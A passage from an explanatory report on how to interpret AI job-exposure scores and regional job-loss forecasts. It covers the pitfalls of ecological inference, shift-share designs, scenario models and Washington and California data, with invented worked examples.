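Now suppose that within each town, exposed and unexposed workers lose their jobs at the same rate. That rate is 4% in towns where 20% of workers are exposed and 6% in towns like Town A, where 40% are. The loss rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 20-point rise in exposure, so the regression line runs from 2% at zero exposure to 12% at full exposure.

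| | Loss rate, exposed workers | Loss rate, other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in towns with 20% exposed | 4% | 4% |
| Truth in towns with 40% exposed | 6% | 6% |
| Truth for all towns together, if equally large | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Goodman's regression | 12% | 2% |

The real difference is about half a point, and it arises only because more exposed workers live in the harder-hit towns. The regression estimates it at 10 points.

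The data would not reveal the mistake. Towns with 30% of workers exposed and a 5% loss rate would fall on the same line, so adding them would make the result look more secure. The false rates also lie within the Duncan–Davis bounds for every town.

Freedman, a Berkeley statistician, used this kind of example to attack the method's use in voting cases. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological regression and voting rights*, proposed what they called the neighborhood model, in which everyone in a neighborhood behaves alike whatever group they belong to. Applied to job losses, it says that $b_e = b_u = a + sX$, so the town's overall rate is

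$$T = (a+sX)X + (a+sX)(1-X) = a + sX$$

Goodman's model gives $T = b_u + (b_e - b_u)X$. Goodman's model and the neighborhood model are both straight lines in $X$ and fit any set of towns equally well, but their coefficients have different meanings. In the example, $a$ is 2% and $s$ is 10%. The 2% is the loss rate of unexposed workers everywhere under Goodman's model, but under the neighborhood model it is the rate for everyone in a town with no exposed jobs.

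Local spending could produce this pattern. Suppose 2% of workers in every town lose their jobs in a normal year. Employers then use AI to freeze pay and cut hours in exposed jobs, without dismissing anyone. Exposed workers spend less, so local shops, restaurants and builders lose business, and they lose more in towns with more exposed workers. If those firms lay off bookkeepers and cooks at the same rate, and the layoffs add up to 1% of all workers for every 10 points of exposure, the towns' loss rates come to exactly 4% and 6%.

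In that example, people did lose jobs because of AI, and the exposed towns did suffer more. But the 12% rate doesn't apply to any worker, and 60% of the jobs lost in Town A belonged to unexposed workers, whom a retraining program for exposed occupations would miss. A cause unrelated to AI, such as a slump in an industry that clusters in the same towns, could also produce these numbers, so estimating the effect of exposure on regional employment requires causal studies.

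### When the line points the wrong way

Kuriwaki and McCartan give a real example from the 1968 presidential election, in which the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate. In South Carolina, Wallace got fewer votes in counties with more Black residents, as one would expect. In North Carolina he got more votes in such counties, so a regression there would wrongly imply that Black voters favored him. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for Wallace. The usual explanation for the North Carolina pattern is that white voters were more likely to back him in counties with large Black populations.

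Researchers can try to correct for such differences by adding other characteristics of each place to the regression and letting the group rates vary with them. The method then requires only that loss rates be unrelated to exposure among otherwise similar places. Kuriwaki and McCartan warn that this can remove the information the method depends on. Controlling for the share of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860 makes the Wallace comparison fairer, but that share is so closely tied to the county's Black population in 1968 that the estimates become unstable. Controlling for education creates the same problem when estimating the effects of exposure, because counties with similar shares of graduates tend to have similar exposure.

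The regression also has to extend its line far beyond the data, since no town consists entirely of exposed workers. Small errors in the towns' loss rates can therefore cause large errors in the estimate. If the two rates in the example were 3.5% and 6.5% instead of 4% and 6%, the estimate for exposed workers would rise from 12% to 15.5%. With rates of 4.5% and 5.5%, it would fall to 8.5%.

Sometimes the result is impossible. King examined voter turnout in 289 precincts of Fulton County, Georgia, where official records show who voted in both 1992 and 1994. Goodman's regression fits the precinct totals very well, but it implies that −20% of the people who stayed home in 1992 voted in 1994. The true figure was 6.3%. A researcher can tell that a negative rate is wrong, but might accept 12% and 2% because they look reasonable.

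### King's method and the dispute over it

King's solution combines the regression with the bounds. For each place, the method draws a line through all the pairs of rates that fit that place's totals. For Town A, the line runs from 15% for exposed workers and 0% for others to 0% for exposed workers and 10% for others. The method then finds the region where the lines from many places cluster and uses it to estimate each place's position on its own line.

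This requires three assumptions:

- The pairs of rates in different places cluster around a single peak, in a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0% and 100%.
- The rates are unrelated to the size of the group, here the share of exposed workers.
- Once the group shares are taken into account, the outcomes in different places are independent. King considers violations of this assumption fairly harmless.

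The second assumption is essentially Goodman's, as Kuriwaki and McCartan point out. King argued that the method can be accurate even when this assumption fails, because the bounds limit how far the estimates can be from the truth. Results from Fulton County support this. The rates there were clearly related to 1992 turnout, but King's method estimated that 4.4% of 1992 nonvoters voted in 1994, close to the true 6.3%. For 1992 voters, it estimated 57%, and the true figure was 56%.

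The method would not correct the regression's error, though. In that example, the lines for all the towns cross at one point, 12% for exposed workers and 2% for others, and King's basic model would estimate those rates with very little uncertainty. Each town's true pair, either 4% and 4% or 6% and 6%, is also on its line, but the totals give no reason to prefer it.

Freedman, Klein, Ostland and Roberts reviewed King's book in 1998. Their review, reprinted as *On "Solutions" to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), tested King's method on data with known answers. They reported that its diagnostics were unreliable and that its estimates were far from the truth and similar to those of ordinary ecological regression, while the neighborhood model did better.

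King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood or misrepresented the method, the earlier literature and their own analyses, and had refused to share their data and software. In *Rejoinder to King* (2009), the reviewers answered that they had used King's program, downloaded from his website. They accepted that the method works when its assumptions hold, but said its diagnostics can't be used to distinguish successes from failures.

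King's argument against the neighborhood model is a good one for voting, because decades of surveys show that racial groups in the same area vote differently. The argument is weaker for AI and jobs. The fall in the national payroll data was limited to young workers, so nobody can assume a large gap between exposed and unexposed workers in every town.

The newest tests partly support both sides. Kuriwaki and McCartan compared several methods on voting data with known answers and found that controlling for other characteristics can help. But all the methods tended to exaggerate how differently racial groups voted. Ansolabehere and Rivers had shown in *Bias in Ecological Regression* that this happens when members of a group act more alike where there are more of them and the groups differ more in places dominated by one of them. If exposed workers are hit hardest in towns with many exposed jobs,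 perhaps because they compete for the same few vacancies, a regression on town totals would probably exaggerate the gap between exposed and other workers in the same way.

King's preferred remedy is better data, and even a small survey can improve estimates based on totals. If Town A surveyed 300 people who held exposed jobs at the start of the year and found that 18 had lost them, the estimated loss rate would be 6%. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 9%, which excludes the regression's 12%.

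### Redrawn boundaries

Results for areas also depend on how their boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Census areas and counties are largely arbitrary, and merging or redrawing them can change the statistics. In Robinson's early example, merging the states into nine divisions strengthened both correlations. Merging averages out much of what makes single places unusual, so the remaining points tend to lie closer to a line.

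A relation can even change direction. Take four invented counties with equal workforces.

| Area | Workers in exposed jobs | Workers who lost jobs |
|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 10% | 4% |
| County 2 | 20% | 8% |
| County 3 | 30% | 2% |
| County 4 | 40% | 6% |
| *Counties 1 and 2 merged* | 15% | 6% |
| *Counties 3 and 4 merged* | 35% | 4% |
| *Counties 1 and 3 merged* | 20% | 3% |
| *Counties 2 and 4 merged* | 30% | 7% |

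Across the four separate counties, exposure and job losses are uncorrelated. If the state merges county 1 with 2 and county 3 with 4, the more exposed area loses fewer jobs. If it merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, the more exposed area loses more, although no worker has moved or changed jobs.

A milder version of the problem already appears in exposure maps, where the District of Columbia scores lower on Digital Planet's index when its suburbs are included.

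King considers this a problem of choosing the wrong statistic. Redrawing a state's counties can change the correlation between them but not the number of exposed workers in the state who lost their jobs. That is right, but some questions are about the areas themselves. If Town A's office workers live and shop in the next town, businesses there lose their spending when they lose their jobs, and a comparison of single towns would miss the connection. Commuting zones suit such a question better. A researcher who finds a relation between counties should at least check that it also holds across commuting zones and states.

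### Exposed counties and Democratic votes

The map that Muro and colleagues made for Brookings makes it easy to draw conclusions about workers from differences between areas. Of the 100 counties most exposed to AI, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and those 62 have 75% of the 100 counties' population.

This is a strong result about counties, since Democrats carried only about one in seven nationwide. The population figure implies that the Democratic counties in the group have, on average, almost twice as many people as the Republican ones. Massachusetts, New York and California also combine high exposure with Democratic majorities, but Arizona and Georgia, both among the 15 most exposed states, voted Republican.

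The finding doesn't show how exposed workers voted. Muro and colleagues put exposure in the Democratic counties at 14% to 19% and describe it as a share of workers, although it is closer to a local exposure average. Even a true share of workers would reveal very little about how those workers voted. Suppose 16% of a county's voters are exposed workers and 60% of all its voters chose the Democrat. The Duncan–Davis bounds on the Democratic vote share are 0% to 100% for exposed workers and 52% to 71% for everyone else, so the county's result is informative mainly about people who are not in exposed jobs.

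The range would narrow only in counties with very lopsided votes. If 90% of the county had voted Democratic, at least 37.5% of its exposed workers must have done so.

The exposure and voting figures may not describe the same people. Voters include students and retirees without jobs, and an accountant who commutes from New Jersey to Manhattan could add to New York County's exposure but vote in New Jersey.

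Muro and colleagues caution that the correlation does not show causation, that they did not measure anyone's partisanship directly, and that the pattern reflects where people work and what skills they have more than ideology. Education is one alternative explanation, because places with many graduates tend to vote Democratic and also have many office jobs. Muro and colleagues also say the results don't mean that Democratic counties face immediate job losses or that worry about AI is turning people into Democrats.

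Muro and colleagues suggest that the most Democratic counties could become hotbeds of voters agitated about AI. That is a prediction about individuals, and it assumes that exposed workers are more anxious than their neighbors. The anxiety could just as well be spread evenly, or be strongest among unexposed workers who depend on office workers' spending. It might also be weak in exposed places. Muro and colleagues cite research by Antoniades, Balcazar and others, which found that AI adoption benefits Democrats by creating jobs and attracting educated workers.

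Bloom and Makridis, whose work the Brookings article also cites, provide better evidence about people. They found that Democrats are more likely than others to use AI and to hold jobs with high exposure. This supports the idea that exposed workers lean Democratic, but it doesn't show how they feel about AI. Using AI more could make someone more or less worried about it.

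## Can exposure forecast job losses in a region?

A forecast of a town's total job losses doesn't need to identify which workers will lose their jobs, so it could avoid ecological inference if exposure reliably predicts changes in local employment. Economists have found that US regions whose industries adopted AI faster had weaker employment growth than other regions. But converting this relative difference into a number of jobs requires further assumptions that regional data can't test.

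### Commuting zones that took up AI faster

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared employment in 722 US commuting zones between 2010 and 2021. Data on AI use by commuting zone are scarce, so Huang estimated it from a federal business survey. The survey gives the percentage of firms in each of 47 industries that used machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition or automated guided vehicles in 2021. Huang averaged the five percentages for each industry, then averaged across industries for each zone, weighting each industry by its share of the zone's jobs in 2010. This estimate of adoption by firms is closer to what a forecaster needs than an exposure score, but it counts driverless warehouse carts as much as software that reads text.

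In a zone one standard deviation higher on this measure, the employment rate (the share of working-age people with a job) fell by 0.976 percentage points and the average wage fell by 2.34%, both relative to other zones. The 95% confidence interval for the employment figure runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 points, and the wage figure is significant only at the 10% level. Huang also checked whether the zones that later took up AI had already been declining, and found no significant difference in their employment between 1980 and 2010. This is some evidence against an older cause.

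The losses were mainly in manufacturing, lower-skilled services and middle-skill occupations. Huang's middle-skill group includes office clerks and salespeople as well as builders and factory workers. Managers, professionals and technicians, many of whom score high on AI exposure measures, had no statistically significant loss. An official who had used those measures to find the affected workers could easily have focused on the wrong occupations.

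Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2024) studied commuting zones from 2000 to 2020 and measured AI by the growth of AI-related professions. They also found lower employment in zones with more AI, and the effect came more through services than manufacturing. Low-skill and production workers lost the most, while employment rose among top earners and in science and engineering jobs. According to Economic Policy's *AI adoption and jobs*, a summary of the research, the drop in the average zone's employment rate was 0.6 points compared with a hypothetical zone with no AI adoption.

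Neither study covers the spread of chatbots, so both are evidence about how earlier kinds of AI affected regions. They use the same research design, and the reliability of their numbers depends largely on it.

### National shifts and local shares

Both studies use a shift-share design, which predicts how hard a national change hits each place from the jobs the place already has:

$$X_r = \sum_k w_{rk}\,g_k$$

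Here $w_{rk}$ is the share of place $r$'s jobs in industry $k$, and $g_k$ is the national change in that industry, called the shift. Suppose AI adoption rises by 5 points in finance and 1 point in every other industry. A zone with 20% of its jobs in finance gets 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and a zone with 5% gets 1.2. The local exposure average has the same form, with national occupation scores in place of the shifts.

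The researcher then regresses each place's change in employment on $X_r$. The result is the effect of AI only if some part of $X_r$ is as good as random. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two ways to meet this condition. One is to have many shifts that are unrelated to other causes of job growth, so that the industries adopting AI fastest weren't also the ones hit by, say, a trade war. The other is to have shares that are unrelated to those causes, so that zones with many finance jobs would have followed the same path as zones with few if there had been no AI.

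The raw data are unlikely to meet either condition. A firm may adopt AI because business is booming, and the boom would hide any job losses from AI. Huang therefore predicted each zone's adoption from its industries' shares of jobs in 1990 and from AI adoption in the same industries in the European Union, and used only the part of American adoption that this prediction explains. A recent boom in American finance can't have influenced job shares in 1990, and it should have little effect on European adoption. A worldwide boom would still distort the results, because it would affect European adoption too.

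Exposure scores are harder to defend as the shifts in a shift-share analysis because occupations with more office work tend to score higher. Remote work changed office work over the same years, which makes its effects hard to separate from those of AI.

The usual standard errors are also too small. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed this with a placebo test. They used real employment changes in 722 commuting zones from 2000 to 2007 and the zones' real job shares in 396 manufacturing industries, but drew the shifts at random, 30,000 times. Random numbers can't affect employment, so a test at the 5% level should find an effect in 5% of the samples. It found one in 48.5% of them with ordinary robust standard errors, and in 38.1% when they allowed for links between zones in the same state.

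A regression of regional job losses on exposure can understate its standard errors, because places with similar jobs share other shocks besides the one being studied. Two insurance towns in different states will both suffer if a hurricane ruins insurers' profits, but the regression counts them as two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose 700 zones each specialize in one of 20 industries, with 35 zones per industry, and the unexplained part of employment growth has a correlation of 0.2 within each industry. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 34 × 0.2 = 7.8 times what the ordinary formula gives, so the true standard error is 2.8 times the reported one. Grouping the zones by state when calculating standard errors doesn't help much, since the two insurance towns are in different states.

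Adão and colleagues developed standard errors that allow for this. Applying them to a well-known study of Chinese imports widened the confidence intervals by 23% to 66%, although the effects remained significant. Huang instead groups zones by state. If Huang's confidence interval for employment widened by 23%, it would only just exclude zero. If it widened by 66%, it would run from a relative loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3. Those percentages come from another dataset and may not apply here. But Adão and colleagues also found that even their own method gives too many false positives when there are few industries, and the European data behind Huang's prediction cover only 27.

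### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

Exposure is also hard to use for the years since 2022 because exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly state unemployment insurance records to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to claim benefits. This risk has typically been 20% to 80% lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the risk in the most exposed occupations leveled off in the following quarters.

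Frank and colleagues found that the gap tracks the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, which began to rise eight months before ChatGPT's release. When they left interest rates out, exposed occupations seemed to do much worse after the release. When they let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure, the post-ChatGPT effect was no longer significant and added almost no explanatory power.

If higher interest rates hurt software and finance more than farming, they hurt San Jose more than a farm town, and San Jose also has the higher exposure score. A map of exposure could then have predicted the job losses of 2022 and 2023 even if interest rates, not AI, caused them, and it would fail when rates fell. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) calls the link between exposure and sensitivity to the wider economy a central concern in this research. It also cites a Danish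 study in which AI adoption was not the main cause of the fall in early-career employment.

The insurance records may miss new graduates who aren't eligible for benefits, so Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that classes graduating from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. In a few states, including California and Washington, the unemployment risk for computer occupations rose after ChatGPT's release, so the timing doesn't rule out AI as a cause there. The records also end in October 2025. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, so a flat trend through 2025 is weak evidence about 2027.

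County evidence is mixed. Yao and Shanoyan compared employment trends across US counties and found that in highly exposed urban counties, employment growth among younger workers weakened after 2022 relative to older workers. Rural counties as a whole showed no similar pattern. Comparing age groups within a county removes the effect of anything that hits all ages alike, such as a plant closing. It doesn't remove the effect of a hiring freeze, which hurts people looking for their first job whether interest rates or AI caused it. The absence of a rural pattern could mean that AI had less effect there, or that there are too few young office workers to measure one. County estimates can also depend on the exposure score. Yin and colleagues found that theirs changed sign depending on which AI rated exposure.

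In national data, too, exposure correlated with falling employment only for younger workers, according to *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco's analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. This suggests just a slight effect on total unemployment so far. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) reports that most exposure-based studies have found no clear relative decline in employment at all.

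### One point less than the neighbors

Between May 2024 and May 2025, employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2%, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026). The exposed occupations trailed by one percentage point, but the same gap can occur without job losses, as it would have if they had grown by 2% and total employment by 3%.

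Regional studies of AI's effect have only the gap to work with. Each place's own job growth is on record, but nobody can observe how much it would have grown without AI. What a regression can estimate is how much worse AI made things in one place than in another. Suppose a perfect study shows that AI left employment growth in Town A one point lower than in Town B, which has the lower exposure under method 1. All of these are possible:

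| | Effect of AI on jobs in Town A | Effect of AI on jobs in Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain | +1% | +2% |
| One loses, one gains | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| Both lose | −3% | −2% |

AI's effect in place $r$ is $c + bE_r$, where $E_r$ is the place's exposure, $b$ is the extra effect of each unit of exposure, and $c$ is the effect AI has on every place equally. The regression estimates $b$, but $c$ is in the constant term, mixed with the effects of interest rates, government spending and everything else that affected the whole country.

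Setting $c$ to zero assumes that AI has no effect on a place without exposed jobs, even though people there buy from, sell to and compete with everyone else. Under that assumption, the towns' exposure differs by 0.055, so a gap of one point means about 18 points of employment for each full unit of exposure. Multiplying by Town A's exposure of 0.28 gives a loss of 5.1%. The 0.6-point loss for the average commuting zone needs similar care, because the hypothetical zone without AI still belongs to a national economy that has it.

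Comparisons between zones mainly miss the effect of AI on national demand. If AI makes insurance and software cheaper, households everywhere can spend more on restaurants and home repairs, which adds jobs in exposed and unexposed zones alike. Huang estimated this effect with a model of the whole economy, calibrated to reproduce the gaps between zones. In the model, if AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 27%, one more adopting firm in every thousand raises the national employment rate by 0.14 points, even though the more exposed zones still do worse than the others. For savings below 30%, the national effect ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 points.

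Those numbers would make a poor forecast, because in the same model one extra adopting firm in a thousand raises national output by more than 5%, which is hard to believe. But the model does show that a negative gap between regions can occur alongside a national gain.

Migration and commuting distort the measured employment gap between regions. Suppose Town A and Town B each have 1,000 workers, and ten people lose their jobs in Town A and find new ones in Town B. Employment falls by 1% in Town A and rises by 1% in Town B, a gap of two points, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed. If the ten instead stay unemployed and move to a distant city, Town A's employment rate partly recovers because they no longer count in its population. Most daily commuting stays within a single commuting zone, but supply chains and remote work cross zone borders. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of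 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists such spillovers among the limits of its regional estimates, because a shift-share design assumes that a shock to one region doesn't affect its neighbors.

### Five technology regions to 2030

A forecaster can also skip the regional employment data and calculate losses from assumptions. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, did this for AI agents, which carry out whole workflows instead of single tasks. They scored 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area, Seattle, Austin, Boston and New York for each year to 2030:

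$$\mathrm{ATE}_o(r,\tau) = V(r,\tau)\sum_t w_{ot}\,\mathrm{CAP}_t\,\mathrm{COV}_{ot}$$

ATE stands for Agentic Task Exposure. For each task $t$ of occupation $o$, $w_{ot}$ is the task's importance, CAP is how well AI can do it, and COV is how much of it an agent can do without handing over to a person. $V$ is adoption in region $r$ and year $\tau$, which follows an S-shaped curve. An occupation with a score of 0.35 or more counts as at moderate risk of displacement.

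| Input | Where it comes from | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and their importance | O*NET | Measured, once for the whole country |
| Jobs by occupation in each region | Federal employer survey, May 2024 | Measured, with many predicted staffing patterns |
| AI capability | Benchmarks and industry reports, matched to 52 abilities | Judgment |
| Workflow coverage | Deductions of 20% to 40% when a task description contains certain keywords | Assumed |
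| Adoption | One curve for each of three tiers of region | Assumed, then compared with surveys |
| Share of at-risk jobs lost | 10%, 20% or 30% | Assumed |
| New jobs created | 50% to 80% of the jobs lost | Assumed, based on earlier automation |

Only $V$ depends on the region, so every regional difference in an occupation's score comes from the assumed curves. Seattle, Austin and Boston share one curve, so each occupation scores the same in all three. By 2027, 70.8% of occupations in the Bay Area pass the cutoff and none do in Seattle or New York, but the cutoff makes the regions look more different than their scores are. Credit analysts, who have one of the highest scores, get 0.43 in the Bay Area, and the formula gives them 0.34 in Seattle, just under the cutoff.

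The speed of adoption matters even more. When Gupta and Kumar reran the calculation with slower and faster curves, the share of Bay Area occupations past the cutoff by 2027 was 2.5% with slow adoption and 87.3% with fast adoption. This range leaves out the much slower speed they found in data on AI job postings, although they say it is included. Their slowest growth rate for the Bay Area is 0.40, and the postings imply about 0.14. At 0.14, with everything else unchanged, no occupation would pass the cutoff even by 2030. Gupta and Kumar point out that postings measure demand for AI workers, not use of AI agents. That's fair, but it means the speed of adoption hasn't been measured directly.

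The keywords are also a problem because they don't trigger a deduction for any of a credit analyst's 11 tasks, while a broader set of phrases that picks up "consult" and "confer" flags four. Judges also score near the top, and Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that the method ignores the legal protections that keep judges in their jobs.

To convert exposure scores into job losses, Gupta and Kumar multiply about 580,000 Bay Area workers in at-risk administrative, financial and legal occupations by assumed loss rates. This gives 58,000 to 174,000 lost jobs. Subtracting the assumed new jobs leaves a net loss of about 12,000 to 87,000. They call these figures scenario bounds and admit that no precedent supports the loss rate.

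One study tested the exposure scores against actual employment. Across 296 pairs of occupation and region, the rank correlation between exposure score and job growth from May 2023 to May 2024 was −0.04, which is close to zero. The study argues that this period was too early for AI agents to have had an effect. The test is weak in any case, because each year's federal employment estimates pool six survey rounds, and the two years share four of them.

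For 2025 they compared industries instead, and found that finance, law and business support shrank by 0.6% over the year to the second quarter while health care, their only low-exposure industry, grew by 3.6%. They also found steep declines in the Bay Area, and argued that interest rates could not explain the regional pattern because they affect all regions equally. Frank and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since a region with many rate-sensitive occupations will suffer more when rates rise.

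Digital Planet instead assumes that adoption follows the same curve everywhere. It then forecasts job losses with one national formula, fitted to how employment changed in past decades when the mix and difficulty of an occupation's tasks changed. The median forecast is 9.3 million lost jobs out of 151 million, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on adoption. If San Jose's forecast of 9.9% scaled in proportion, its range would be roughly 3% to 21%. Digital Planet describes its results as scenarios and deliberately leaves out new jobs for lack of solid evidence, which newspaper readers who see only "9.9% of jobs" won't know.

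### Building a range for one town

A more honest forecast shows its assumptions and carries their uncertainty through to the answer. The simplest version is

$$\text{change in jobs} = D - E \times A \times C$$

where $E$ is the share of a town's work that is exposed, $A$ is the share of that work for which employers actually use AI, $C$ is the part of the affected work that turns into fewer jobs, and $D$ is the growth in jobs from higher demand.

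For Town A, $E$ is 28% under method 1. This example assumes that $A$ lies between 16% and 33%, close to Microsoft's usage estimates for rural and metropolitan counties, and that $C$ lies between 10% and 50%. $C$ would be 50% if AI halved the time a task takes and the employer turned all the saved time into staff cuts. It could be higher if AI did some tasks alone. These inputs are illustrative. Microsoft's figures count people who use AI, not the share of exposed work done with it, and nobody has measured $C$ for a town.

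| Loss of jobs before demand growth | 10% turned into fewer jobs | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of 16% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Adoption of 33% | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

In a town with 10,000 jobs, the range of 0.4% to 4.6% means about 45 to 460 jobs lost. If demand growth from cheaper services and higher incomes adds 1% to the town's jobs, the net change ranges from a gain of about 0.6% to a loss of 3.6%, so the town could gain or lose jobs overall.

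Better exposure scores would hardly narrow the range of forecasts. Switching from method 1 to method 2 lowers Town A's exposure from 28% to 24%, which cuts every loss in the table by a seventh. The assumed range for adoption changes the losses by a factor of two, and the range for $C$ changes them by a factor of five. Town B, with 22.5% exposed under method 1, would lose a fifth less than Town A if the other inputs were the same, but about as much if its adoption were 20% and Town A's were 16%.

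National employment data can limit $C$ somewhat. Suppose the data ruled out a fall of more than 2% in clerical jobs relative to manual ones. Under method 1, the two occupations' scores differ by 0.5. With 33% adoption in both, the relative loss is 0.5 × 0.33 × $C$, so $C$ can be at most 12%. With 16% adoption, it could be as high as 25%. A finding of no effect therefore rules out less when adoption is low. For this reason, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* recommends that employment trackers also report how many hours people in each occupation use AI. The calculation assumes that demand for clerical and manual work would otherwise have grown equally fast.

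The forecast also needs a date, because the inputs above describe roughly the present and AI systems are improving quickly. If exposure rose to 40% and adoption to 60% by 2030, a $C$ of 50% would mean a loss of 12% before accounting for demand growth. Forecasters who expect rapid progress should build that expectation into the inputs, where others can see it and disagree.

Finally, a forecast has to add AI's effect to a baseline of what would happen to the town's jobs without it. State projections may already include part of that effect, because they start from national projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has adjusted somewhat, and conservatively, for AI. Subtracting a separate AI loss could count that part twice. Extending past trends is a reasonable alternative. According to Anthropic's March 2026 labor market report, the government's occupational forecasts have added little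 predictive value beyond such an extension, and most of the roughly one-quarter of US jobs once considered vulnerable to offshoring kept growing healthily over the next decade.

Any forecast that claims to do better than the trend should name in advance a result that would count against it. Gupta and Kumar did this when they predicted that the correlation between their scores and job growth would strengthen from −0.04 to below −0.15 in the May 2025 employment data, which the government released in May 2026.

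## What can a local policymaker conclude from an exposure figure?

Most local officials see a single figure rather than a forecast with its assumptions written out. For example, on December 1, 2026, Washington State's Employment Security Department published an estimate that 25% of the state's employment, or about 874,600 jobs, was in occupations exposed to AI.

### The Washington brief

Emily Robertson, a regional economist at the department, wrote the brief. The Daily Chronicle reported that she combined existing exposure research with current job data and compared exposure with wages and projected growth. According to The Seattle Focal's *State report* (2026), an occupation counts as exposed if language models could save significant time on at least half of its tasks.

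By that definition, 30% of jobs in Seattle-King County are in exposed occupations, compared with 13% in both north-central and south-central Washington. Office and administrative work makes up 31% of exposed jobs, and computer and mathematical work another 26%. The department rates 64% of the state's jobs as having low or no exposure. The remaining 11% have no rating.

The department warns that the figures don't predict whether jobs will disappear or show whether employers have adopted AI. It describes exposure measures as subjective and the brief as an initial exploration.

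The unrated 11% is about 385,000 jobs. If all of them were exposed, the state's share would be 36% instead of 25%. That range is wide, but Seattle-King County probably still has a larger exposed share than north central Washington, which could catch up only if more than 17% of its jobs were unrated and all of those were exposed.

The definition of exposure affects the figure more than the missing ratings do, because the share of workers counted as exposed depends heavily on how much weight the definition gives to added software. The figure of 874,600 also counts whole jobs, although up to half of the tasks in them may be unexposed.

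Two other numbers in the brief are easy to misuse. In late June 2026, 23.7% of Washington businesses used AI for at least one business function, compared with 20.6% nationally, but this measure counts a firm that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot the same as one that has automated its billing. The brief also cites a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, which is a national result, probably from an early version of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Neither number justifies The Seattle Focal's headline, which calls Seattle-King County "most affected", because the brief doesn't measure effects.

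### Sorting the claims

Here is how some typical claims fare with an exposure figure and local job counts as the only evidence.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Clerical work is a large share of jobs here" | Supported | It needs only a count of jobs. In Washington, exposed office and administrative jobs alone are about 8% of employment. |
| "Building work here has little exposure to language models" | Supported | The main scores agree on this. It doesn't cover robots. |
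| "A quarter of the state's jobs are in exposed occupations" | Supported with a range | The range is 25% to 36% on the department's definition, and other definitions give very different figures. |
| "We are among the more exposed areas" | Supported with a range | It holds if the area stays near the top when the scores change and the job counts vary within their error. |
| "We will lose this many jobs" | Unsupported | It also needs adoption, staffing decisions and new demand, which for Town A gave anything from a small gain to a loss of 3.6%. |
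| "Our exposed workers are the ones losing work" | Unsupported | It needs job losses by occupation. |
| "We rank 14th" | Unsupported | Too many places have nearly the same score. |

Washington State as a whole counts as one of the more exposed states. Digital Planet puts it among the six jurisdictions with the largest share of jobs at risk, along with the District of Columbia, Massachusetts, Virginia, Maryland and Colorado. SmartAsset counts only 5.7% of the state's jobs as highly exposed, but that is three times its figure for Mississippi. The two sources disagree widely on the level of exposure, but both put Washington above average.

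An area's exposure figure can't show whether exposed workers are the ones losing jobs in a bad quarter. The Washington Employment Security Department reported a loss of 17,300 jobs from June to September 2025. Professional and business services lost 5,400, which could fit an AI explanation, but government lost 5,600, and financial activities, which has many exposed occupations, gained 600. Industry totals also don't show whether the people who left were clerks or janitors.

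### Evidence a local body can collect

Unemployment claims come closest to showing which occupations are losing work, and California already sorts them by exposure. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) built the tracker with the state and describe it in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. Claimants choose their last occupation from a list. The tracker gives that occupation two scores, one for what language models could do and one for observed use of Claude, and puts the top quarter of scores in a high-exposure group.

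Through May 2026 the tracker showed no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. On the first score, these occupations produced 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019, but the change was not statistically significant. Among people with a bachelor's degree, high-exposure claims rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. In the San Francisco Bay Area they rose by more than 50% and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. But the average exposure of Bay Area claims began to rise months before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Technology firms were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic.

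Hyman and colleagues tested the tracker on six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims from these firms ran at about 100 a week before the layoffs and jumped the week they happened. Roughly 58% of the dismissed workers filed within ten weeks. This is good evidence that claims pick up office layoffs quickly, but weaker evidence that the tracker can distinguish AI layoffs from others, since dismissing the same people for another reason would have produced the same jump.

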